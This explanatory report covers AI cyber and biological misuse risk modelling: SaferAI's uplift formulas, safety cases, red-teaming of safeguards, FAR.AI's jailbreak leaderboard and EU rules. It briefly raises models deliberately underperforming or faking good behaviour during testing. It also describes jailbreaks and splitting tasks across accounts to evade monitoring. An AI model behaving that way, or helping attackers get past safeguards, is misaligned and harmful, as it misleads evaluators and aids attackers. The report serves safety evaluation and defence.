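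Google DeepMind's framework for cyber evaluations treats an attack as a chain of steps, so that an evaluator can test a model on the steps that hold attackers back rather than on whichever hacking exercises are available. The company's researchers started with records of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from Google's Threat Intelligence Group and the security company Mandiant. They listed seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks (which exploit flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about).

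In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) started from this list to build cyber risk models for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They found that a type such as phishing covers only one step of an attack, so they worked with security experts to describe complete attacks. Each scenario combines an actor, a target and a method. The actors range from hobbyists to the most capable states.

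There were too many combinations to model in detail, so Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that had been common in the past, dropped unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only those in which they expected AI to help. This left nine scenarios, including phishing by hobbyists, ransomware attacks on small and large companies, sabotage of infrastructure, and espionage by a state. They took the steps in each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 objectives, such as gaining access to a network or moving between its machines.

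### A scenario as a calculation

Researchers often develop scenarios and numerical estimates separately, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) observes. SaferAI combines them by giving every part of the scenario a number:

**Expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × damage per successful attack**

Each p is the chance that attackers succeed at a step, given that they succeeded at the steps before it. An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the calculation multiplies these chances.

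In this invented example, 200 criminal groups each attempt a four-step attack five times a year, and each successful attack costs the victim $2 million.

| | Without AI | With AI | With AI and a safeguard on step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per group | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Total attempts | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Success at each step | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.5, **0.8**, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 |
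| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| Successful attacks | 30 | 120 | 60 |
| Expected harm | $60 million | $240 million | $120 million |

AI doubles both the number of attempts these groups can make and their chance of succeeding at the second step. Together, these changes multiply the harm by four.

The developer then adds a safeguard that removes all of AI's help with the second step. A test of that step would show the safeguard working perfectly, because attackers' success rate there is back to what it was without AI. But the harm is still $120 million, twice the baseline, because the groups still make twice as many attempts. This resembles the intrusion campaigns that Anthropic investigated, in which AI saved attackers labour at nearly every stage.

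Murray and colleagues call a rise in the chance of success "efficacy uplift" and a rise in the number of attacks "volume uplift". Both equal 2 in this example. They also look for "target uplift", the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims. They found that no single factor accounted for most of the added harm across the nine scenarios, so a developer that measured only one factor could miss much of that harm.

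SaferAI's models leave out an important factor, which is whether attackers can get past the developer's safeguards. They assume that every attacker has full use of the AI. Murray and colleagues justify this on the grounds that people can still jailbreak the leading AI models, but they suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. In the invented example, suppose that only 40% of the groups can get past the safeguards, and that these groups are otherwise like the rest. The harm is then 40% of the $240 million with AI plus 60% of the $60 million without it, or $132 million.

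A developer choosing between safeguards needs this factor more than any other, and probably needs a separate value for each access path. For known biological weapons in early 2026, Anthropic would have used a low value for its public app, but the correct value for the contractor platforms was close to 1. The developer also has to allow for groups that switch to another company's model.

### How experts' estimates enter

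SaferAI first used historical cases and published statistics to estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get negligible help from AI. It then asked experts how the factors would change as AI improves, because no data link a model's test scores to the success of real attacks. The questions were based on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, a benchmark based on 40 real software flaws. A typical question was roughly, "If AI can solve this exercise, how often will attackers who use it succeed at this step?"

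Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Covering it fully would have required 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers skipped steps at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and gave a second set.

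These ranges have to carry through to the final figure. Suppose an expert thinks the groups in the invented example will each make 6 to 14 attempts with AI and succeed at the second step 60% to 90% of the time. If everything else stays the same, the harm could range from $108 million to $378 million. However, both factors are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest at once. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a random value for each factor from the expert's range, calculating the harm, and repeating the process many times. The result is a distribution of possible outcomes instead of a single figure, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains.

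In SaferAI's version, each run uses the ranges of one randomly chosen expert, which preserves disagreement between experts. If half of them expect about $100 million of harm and the other half about $1 billion, the results form two clusters. Averaging their estimates first would give about $550 million, which none of them believes.

The experts disagreed, especially about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage they cause. They were closer on probabilities, though this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should have given wider ranges, but some gave ranges that were barely wider. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

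For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the nine experts with five personas played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A human expert checked the personas' answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare the two groups, the personas' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

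Such differences grow when the model multiplies the factors. If one expert's estimates of the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage are each half of another's, the resulting total is one eighth as large. In SaferAI's comparison, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts' estimates. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

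Murray and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score to define the state of the art, so the model was in effect estimating how much a model like itself would help attackers. They describe the results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### False precision and linked steps

Some of SaferAI's results show how easily a calculation can produce a misleading number. In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected harm fell when attackers had AI. This happened partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because of the shape of the ranges they gave.

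Expected harm depends on the average of each factor, but experts tend to report the most likely value. For quantities, SaferAI calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the damage from an attack is most likely $2 million but could range from $1 million to $9 million. The average is then (1 + 8 + 9) / 6, or $3 million. If a simulated expert gives the same most likely value but a narrower range of $1 million to $3 million, the average falls to $2 million. AI then appears to have reduced the damage by a third, although the expert did not predict a reduction.

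SaferAI's highest estimate of uplift at the time, for phishing by hobbyists, also needs caution because neither benchmark tests social engineering. The simulated experts had to infer how well a model deceives people from how well it solves hacking exercises.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 22 experts. The participants doubted that more detailed models would help when the data are this poor, because detail can create a false sense of accuracy. They thought combining several weak sources of evidence might at least give the right order of magnitude.

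Poor estimates can still be useful for comparing safeguards. In the invented example, restoring the second step halves the harm whether a successful attack costs $2 million or $10 million. An error in the damage figure changes every total by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which safeguard works best. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about using several models. If the models give different estimates of annual damage but the same ranking of safeguards, a developer can have some confidence in the ranking. The ranking is much less helpful for deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release.

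Dependence between steps is harder to fix. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be very good or very poor at hacking. Attackers who use it succeed at each of four steps 90% of the time if it is good and 10% of the time if it is poor. The average success rate for each step is 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives about 6%. But the real chance of a complete attack is about 33%, roughly five times as high, because a model that is good at one step is good at them all.

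SaferAI reduces this error by asking for each step's success rate at a given benchmark score, assuming the previous step succeeded. This works to the extent that the score measures the skill the steps share. The method doesn't account for partial success, such as when an attacker gets into a network but leaves traces that make later detection more likely.

Modelling every link between factors soon becomes impractical, because five factors have 10 possible pairs and ten have 45. Jackson and colleagues found that most current models treat the factors as independent. They also discuss a larger Bayesian network as an alternative, a diagram in which the probabilities for each factor depend on the factors that feed into it. Such a network can include defences, which SaferAI's models mostly omit. But a factor with ten yes-or-no inputs needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations, and experts would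 have to supply most of them. A standard network also can't represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

### Scenarios nobody listed

A total covers only the scenarios someone included. If those scenarios are a small part of the danger, the total will be too low even if it is calculated perfectly, which is why the workshop participants regarded many current estimates as lower bounds. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that omitted scenarios are the main limitation of current risk analysis. It warns of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, and proposes a process for systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios.

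SaferAI's selection rules make this problem more likely. They favour attacks that have been common and exclude hobbyists who attack critical infrastructure, because hobbyists generally can't do so. That is sensible for a model of today's crime, but it leaves out a case in which AI could matter greatly. The calculation also works poorly for such cases. If no hobbyists attempt an attack without AI, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero even once AI makes the attack possible for them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach.

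Jackson and colleagues describe one candidate, a method by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others. Instead of starting from known attacks, its users work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access and what it could affect, and ask how each could contribute to harm. They also trace paths from the system to a harm and from a harm back to the system. Starting from what the system can access might have led someone to Binance's internal AI tool, which the hackers used to reach other engineers' computers. But the answers still depend on the users' imagination.

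### Reasoning backwards from an attack

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work backwards to the decisions that allowed it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Stephen Casper et al., Belfer Center, October 2026) does this for a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It examines how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to one, outlines two hypothetical attacks, and makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

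In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper defined a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper predicted that the attack will probably involve biology, chemistry or cyber, the areas that developers and government institutes already worry about most. Casper also expects that it will probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

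Predictions like these are useful because people can compare them with what happens. A developer that thinks its own safeguards are strong could learn from an attack that got through them. But "poorly safeguarded" needs a definition in advance. Otherwise, critics could apply the label to any closed model that had helped an attacker, and the prediction could hardly fail. For example, if an attacker had used Anthropic's contractor platforms, people could have argued about whether to count the public app's safeguards or the platforms' missing filters.

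The definition of an event also determines which incidents can test the predictions. The soldier who blew up a Cybertruck in Las Vegas caused far too little harm to qualify. The Binance theft, two weeks after the paper came out, was several times the $1 billion threshold, but it was robbery rather than terrorism.

A pre-mortem can't show how likely an attack is, because it begins by assuming that one has happened. It helps with the steps in the formula, but not much with the number of actors or attempts. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical and often rest on speculative worst cases. It also notes that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable technology that they can easily adapt. That preference is a good reason to expect few attempts at an elaborate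 biological attack, but it is less reassuring about simpler attacks, since a chatbot is itself cheap and easy to use.

### Grades for the developers' frameworks

Developers' frameworks contain very little of this structure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The risk-modelling criteria covered whether a company sets out threat scenarios and the paths to harm, prioritises the most severe and probable ones, updates them with red-teaming findings, and has outsiders validate them.

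The median overall score was 18%. Meta scored highest on risk modelling with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%, and the others scored between 4% and 29%. The wider category of risk identification also covers how companies choose which risks to consider and how they look for new ones:

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 38% |
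| Meta | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 27% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 5% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 21% |

Meta earned its score by publishing a concrete scenario for each catastrophic outcome. In one, AI carries out an entire attack on a well-protected corporate network for much less than the same service costs on the black market. This scenario describes the task, the harm and a baseline (the black-market price), but leaves out the actor and the access path. xAI set out five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, which Stelling and colleagues call the only published risk model in any of the frameworks.

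None of the twelve companies gave probabilities or severity scores for its scenarios, and none stated its risk tolerance (the most risk it will accept) as a combination of probability and severity. A developer that had calculated an expected harm of $120 million would therefore have had nothing in its framework to compare that figure with. All twelve scored 10% or less on finding kinds of risk that nobody had listed before.

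The grades measure what companies wrote, not whether they do it or how well it works, a limitation Stelling and colleagues recognise. Anthropic came first overall with a framework from May 2025, the month the gap on its contractor platforms began. xAI came second on risk modelling, yet its Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak in most of FAR.AI's subjects. A good written scenario didn't protect either company's model. xAI's 5% for risk treatment does, however, reflect how little it had written about safeguards.

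SaferAI, which did the grading, develops risk models and so has an interest in risk modelling. Low scores were to be expected because it based the criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. Comparing AI companies with one another may be fairer. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

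Other graders have reached different rankings. AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. The grades also don't cover Anthropic's new framework version, released in February 2026.

### How much detail to publish

Outsiders can check a scenario only if it is published. Murray and colleagues published their estimates partly so that other experts could identify exactly where they disagree, which is difficult with a phrase such as "meaningful uplift". But a detailed scenario could help an attacker. In the invented example, the third step has the lowest success rate, so someone planning the attack would learn which step they most need help with. The danger is probably small for common cyberattacks, whose steps are already in MITRE ATT&CK. It is greater for biological weapons,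 where no comparable public catalogue exists and a list of the hardest steps could save an expert a lot of time.

Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure. A developer could publish the actors, the access paths, the baseline and the general stages of an attack, and show the individual steps and their success rates only to vetted reviewers. Publishing the actors and access paths gives attackers little help, because they reveal nothing about how to make a weapon.

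Keeping whole scenarios secret makes gaps harder to find. Anthropic redacted one of the eight scenarios in its February report, so readers couldn't tell whether that scenario covered contractors.

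## Testing safeguards against a stated scenario

A written threat scenario specifies whom testers should imitate and which harm to prevent. Their results can support one of two kinds of safety case described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. An inability case is an argument that the model isn't skilled enough to help anyone cause the harm. A control case is an argument that, even though the model is skilled enough, the safeguards keep that skill from people who would misuse it.

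### The inability argument for cyber

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, November 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. It was written for the UK AI Security Institute with the research organisation GovAI. The developer first divides cyber risk into combinations of an attacker, a method and a target, such as a non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Only the easiest combinations need testing, because a model that fails at those will very likely fail at harder ones. The developer then chooses practice tasks to represent them, usually capture-the-flag challenges. Finally, the developer tests the model and explains why a failure reflects a lack of skill rather than a badly run test.

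When *Safety case template for frontier AI* appeared, developers relied largely on arguments like this, often without stating them. The argument is convenient because it holds no matter who uses the model. If a model can't help a burglar open even the cheapest padlock, an access path the developer overlooked does no harm.

In its post *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the AI Security Institute wrote that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. Near the threshold, it matters more whether the practice tasks resemble real attacks, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is deliberately underperforming.

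Models then improved quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a 50% success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The Institute also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Two models tested later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

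On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had not planted any way in. The Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, but no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

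These conditions make the test a poor guide to how Astra would do against a well-defended company. Even so, switching off the safeguards is the right way to find out what a model can do, and it would be very hard to argue that a model with these results can't manage even the easiest harmful task. A developer can still make this inability argument for small or old models, but for the leading ones it now has to show that the safeguards work.

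### The claims in a misuse safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such an argument. In it, a hypothetical developer has an AI assistant capable enough to be dangerous without safeguards. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm per year, measured for example in deaths or financial damage.

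The actor is a novice working alone, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Three claims support the conclusion:

- The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one specified route to harm.
- The added risk on that route stays below the limit as long as the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its procedures.
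- The safeguards will remain in place and keep working.

Clymer and colleagues devote most of the paper to the claim about the specified route. The only evidence they list for the claim that no other route matters is experts' assessment of the model's capability tests. A biology developer that followed this example in 2025 could have excluded state-supported virologists when making this second claim, before testing any safeguards.

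There is also little evidence that safeguards will remain in place. It consists of the developer's own procedures and a judgement that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, however, an internal setting had already switched them off.

### Measuring the effort to get past the safeguards

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers every stage of the specified route. They keep this set from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to the test. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to fulfil the requests, in any order and any wording. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

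Account bans complicate this, because a tester who is locked out stops producing data. The developer therefore doesn't ban anyone in the main test, but tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their scores. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use. Measuring safeguards separately is practical, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that failures can arise from components that work correctly in isolation. A final test with all the safeguards switched on would help catch these failures.

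The developer also has to show that the test errs on the side of caution. The requests must represent what a novice would need, and the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than the real ones. The testers must be more capable than the average novice and have at least the same resources. They also need a reason to try hard, so the developer pays bonuses for success and doesn't recruit people who own shares in the company. The assistant must also behave as it would in real use. Part of the evidence for this is that models in 2025 didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably throughout testing. This is itself an inability argument, so the developer needs to recheck it with every new model.

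The test depends closely on the scenario. In the example, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. During the test, it also updates them whenever a tester has fulfilled three requests, because experts think a novice can't use more than three answers a day. This schedule is reasonable for someone who asks a chatbot questions between sessions of practical work, but it would overstate the protection against someone running AI agents, who could use hundreds of answers before the next daily update.

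### Turning effort into risk

Knowing that a jailbreak takes 40 hours doesn't tell a developer whether the model is safe to release. A bored teenager would give up, but someone planning a year-long project would not. Clymer and colleagues therefore feed the testers' results into an uplift model, a calculation that asks how many people would still persist and succeed:

**Expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

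Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to persist, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who persists for time t. The integral averages this chance over everyone who tries. SaferAI's harm formula also multiplies attempts, chance of success and damage, but it breaks the chance of success into steps instead of relating it to time.

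The developer makes this calculation without the assistant and again with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift. (In the paper's formula for the case without AI, the success curve is that of the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake. Taken literally, no safeguarded assistant could ever appear to add risk.)

The effect of safeguards is measured as lost time. In an invented example, a novice can use one answer a day, and getting past the safeguards takes two extra days per answer. Each answer then takes three days instead of one, so a novice who persists for 180 days makes as much progress as one who uses an unprotected assistant for 60.

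Suppose that 100 people make an attempt each year, each success causes $50 million of damage, and the developer's limit is $50 million of added harm. The percentages are the chances of success:

| | People | No AI | Unprotected assistant | Safeguards cost 2 days per answer | Safeguards cost 1 day per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up after 30 days | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Give up after 90 days | 30 | 1% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
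| Give up after 180 days | 10 | 4% | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Expected successes | | 0.7 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Expected harm | | $35 million | $280 million | $40 million | $95 million |
| Uplift | | | $245 million | $5 million | $60 million |

Without safeguards, the assistant adds $245 million of harm, far above the limit. Safeguards that make each answer take two days longer to get reduce this to $5 million, so the developer can release the assistant. If they add only one day, the added harm is $60 million and the developer can't release it. A moderate error in the red-team results could therefore reverse the decision.

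The calculation rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false, but think the developer can make all of them cautious. This is hard for the assumption that the number of attempts is the same with and without AI. Suppose the assistant's reputation encourages 200 people to try instead of 100, even though the safeguards work as well as before. At two days per answer, the harm is then $80 million, which is $45 million more than without AI. But if the developer cautiously enters 200 as the number of attempts, the formula uses it both with and without AI and gives an uplift of only $10 million. The developer needs a separate number of attempts for each case, as in SaferAI's formula.

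The other inputs are also hard to check. Nobody has good data on how long would-be attackers persist, so experts have to guess. Clymer and colleagues describe the calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but prefer it to having no model. That is reasonable, since a developer that releases an AI model has made some such guess anyway.

### Updating the estimate after release

Many more people look for jailbreaks after release than before it, and some publish what they find. In the invented example, the developer's red team keeps searching for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets, and the developer recalculates the risk as the results come in. A new technique that cut the time needed to get an answer from two days to one would raise the estimated uplift from $5 million to $60 million. The developer would then have one month to repair the safeguards or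 restrict access.

A month is enough only if the harm takes much longer than that to prepare. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices still had a lot of work to do. They leave faster threats as an open problem, and cyber misuse can be one of these. GPT-6.2 Astra's five-hour run on Zero Energy, even allowing for the model's head start, suggests a month could be far too slow for an intrusion by a capable model.

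The month also starts only when the developer notices the problem, and the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms lasted eleven months.

### The Institute's five steps

Clymer and colleagues built their example on a more general procedure. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. The developer can turn a usage rule, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent them. The Institute advises adding which actors the developer has considered and what it assumes.
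2. List the planned safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful help, some keep certain people off the system, and some maintain the other safeguards over time. Protection against theft of the model is outside the procedure.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for example from red-teaming or automated tests. Outsiders should produce some of the evidence or review it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were strong enough at release.
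5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the conclusion. The developer should show its reasoning to relevant outsiders and, ideally, publish a version with sensitive details removed.

If the requirement in step 1 is to prevent malicious cyberattacks, a developer would have to fail itself or quietly interpret "prevent" more loosely, because no safeguard prevents every attack. If the requirement is instead a limit on expected harm from named actors over a stated period, a test can show that the developer has exceeded it. The procedure doesn't set that limit, however, so it can make a developer's reasoning visible without establishing how much risk is acceptable.

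### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

The Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0, which FAR.AI published in July 2026 with its *AI Security Leaderboard*, avoids estimating risk. Instead, it asks whether a model withstands attacks that other developers already know how to stop. It has only one requirement, which combines several conditions:

| Part of the requirement | Meaning in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
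| The developer uses "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" | Defences that several developers have described publicly and already use in their products |
| They withstand any "known or readily discoverable" version of the listed jailbreaks | Combinations of the 67 techniques behind the leaderboard, which exclude attacks that adapt to the model's responses |
| No such jailbreak works "reliably" | In FAR.AI's tests, a jailbreak is reliable if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a subject |
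| The model doesn't give "operational compliance" | Specific, usable help with the harmful request, as opposed to a general or evasive answer |
| The rule applies to the most severe misuse | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks |

FAR.AI also recommends ways to meet the standard, but a developer can use other means. The recommendations include monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, and filtering requests and answers independently.

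The standard is the same for every company, so an outsider can compare models without guessing how many attackers there are or how long they persist. But it can't establish that a release is safe, because it doesn't specify an actor, a baseline or a limit on harm. A model would still meet the standard if a jailbreak worked on half the requests in a subject, although half the answers might be enough for someone who already knows the rest. FAR.AI's tests also used ordinary chat requests through each company's API, not agents, and didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

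FAR.AI acknowledges most of this. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Failing is therefore more informative than passing. Governments could sensibly use the standard to exclude badly protected models from public contracts, as FAR.AI suggests.

### Tests that could expose a gap

To look for gaps in a scenario, the developer can keep the harmful goal the same and vary the circumstances, deciding before each test what result would count as failure.

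| What to vary | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Actor skill | Give the same goal to novices, subject specialists and experienced red-teamers, with and without the model | Any group gains more than the limit for that group, even if the average gain is acceptable |
| Access path | Send a harmless prompt that should trigger the classifier through every route to the model | A route doesn't block and log the prompt, and no approved exemption explains why |
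| Split requests | Ask testers to complete a whole task using several sessions or accounts | They finish before monitoring connects the parts and alerts a reviewer |
| Older models | Repeat the tests on every model the company still offers | Any older model gives more uplift than the limit allows |
| Neighbouring subjects | Request help with comparable harms just outside the protected subject | The model helps, monitoring doesn't flag it, and nobody has recorded a decision to accept that |

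Skill at getting past safeguards is different from knowledge of the subject. The red-teamers in Clymer and colleagues' example get more answers than a novice would, while a virologist might need fewer. In the invented calculation, a virologist who needs only ten answers loses 20 days to the safeguards, which hardly matters in a year-long project. Testing only the red-teamers would not reveal this. When the subject is dangerous, specialists can work on a harmless task of similar difficulty, as long as the safeguards treat it the same way.

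Test results should be reported separately for each access path, because an average can hide a path with no protection. If 99% of harmful requests come through a public app that blocks them all, and 1% come through a contractor platform that blocks none, the company's overall blocking rate is 99%. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, recommends judging the safeguards separately for each major way a company offers a model. The developer also has to judge them separately for internal tools and contractor platforms.

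When a task is split across several requests, testers have to score the finished task. In Trajectory Labs' test of Fable 5.1, four sessions ended in a working exploit even though each request was permitted on its own, so a count of forbidden answers would have missed them. The staff who monitor misuse shouldn't know which accounts belong to testers. The developer should also repeat the test under its zero-retention arrangements, because monitoring can't connect conversations that the company hasn't stored.

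Results for one version of a model don't carry over to another. FAR.AI's red-teamer found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5, but the newer model had as many or more in every other subject. The developer also has to test its cheaper models. The bird flu researcher used two of Anthropic's weaker models, so testing only the best one would have missed that case.

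For biology, neighbouring subjects include new toxins, and for weapons they include guidance software and the purchase of restricted parts. The tests should also include legitimate requests from the same fields. Otherwise, a developer could pass by blocking everything, as Anthropic nearly did with biology on Fable 5. The GovAI report recommends publishing how often safeguards block harmless requests, and a developer could also count a rate above a preset limit as a failure.

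Three skill levels, five access paths, two request formats (whole or split), four models and six subjects make 720 combinations, which would be expensive to test in full. Testers can run the access-path check on every combination because it needs only a test prompt and a look at the log. Trials with specialists are much more expensive, so they should start with combinations seen in real cases, such as a trained scientist who uses an older model through a reseller.

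### How far to trust the results

Unlike real attackers, paid testers can't break the law and may get bored, and there are far fewer of them. Clymer and colleagues compensate by recruiting people with more skill than a novice and giving them at least the same resources. FAR.AI's results suggest that a tester's skill affects how many weaknesses they find more than where they find them. Its red-teamer found many more jailbreaks than random search did, but across the two vulnerable models, both methods succeeded most in roughly the same subjects. If this holds more widely, tests like random search can show where to look, but a developer needs skilled testers to judge how bad the problem is.

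Outsiders can widen the search, but companies often make this difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that independent researchers face confidentiality agreements, inconsistent reporting channels and unclear legal protection, because looking for harmful answers breaks the companies' usage rules. Malicious users have no reason to follow those rules. Gleave has a stake in the issue because he leads FAR.AI, which does this kind of testing, but the complaint is plausible. Companies could fix much of the problem by giving researchers explicit permission.

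A failed search doesn't prove that the safeguards have no hole, whether it used human testers or FAR.AI's random combinations. By the same rule of thumb, if 30 testers all fail, as many as one in ten similar people could still succeed. The developer can check how well the testers search by secretly weakening one safeguard in a test copy of the system. If they don't find that hole, their failure to find others is weak evidence that no others exist.

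Better testing doesn't help if the scenario is wrong. In the invented example, novices add $5 million of expected harm a year. If the assistant also raises one expert team's chance of causing $1 billion of damage by 10 percentage points, that adds another $100 million. The conclusion that the assistant adds less than $50 million would then be false, even if every measurement of the novices were correct.

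The tests in the table can reveal some of these errors, but only along the five dimensions they vary. Critics, preferably people who didn't write the scenario, therefore need to challenge the claim that no other route matters. Companies already pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, and could also pay them to find credible actors or access paths that the safety case leaves out. Someone then has to decide whether to act on what they find. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in other safety-critical industries, a designated risk owner either accepts the residual risk or spends more to reduce it.

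## What developers must write down before release

A risk owner can judge only the risks described to them. At first, each developer decided what that description contained. The EU and California now prescribe parts of it, and New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. These rules require a lot of evidence about the model but much less about who might misuse it and how.

### The EU Code of Practice

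The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models on the market. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

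The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. The developer lists the risks the model could pose, writes scenarios for each, analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

Developers must always assess four risks, according to the Georgetown research centre CSET: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; loss of control over the AI; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in April 2025, but as a signatory it still has to assess manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) summarises as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of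 society.

A platform that spies on a whole country could plausibly belong on that longer list. But the experts who led the drafting read the Act as covering mainly risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Many of the users in Anthropic's September cases worked with its cheaper models, so a developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover those users' scams and surveillance tools.

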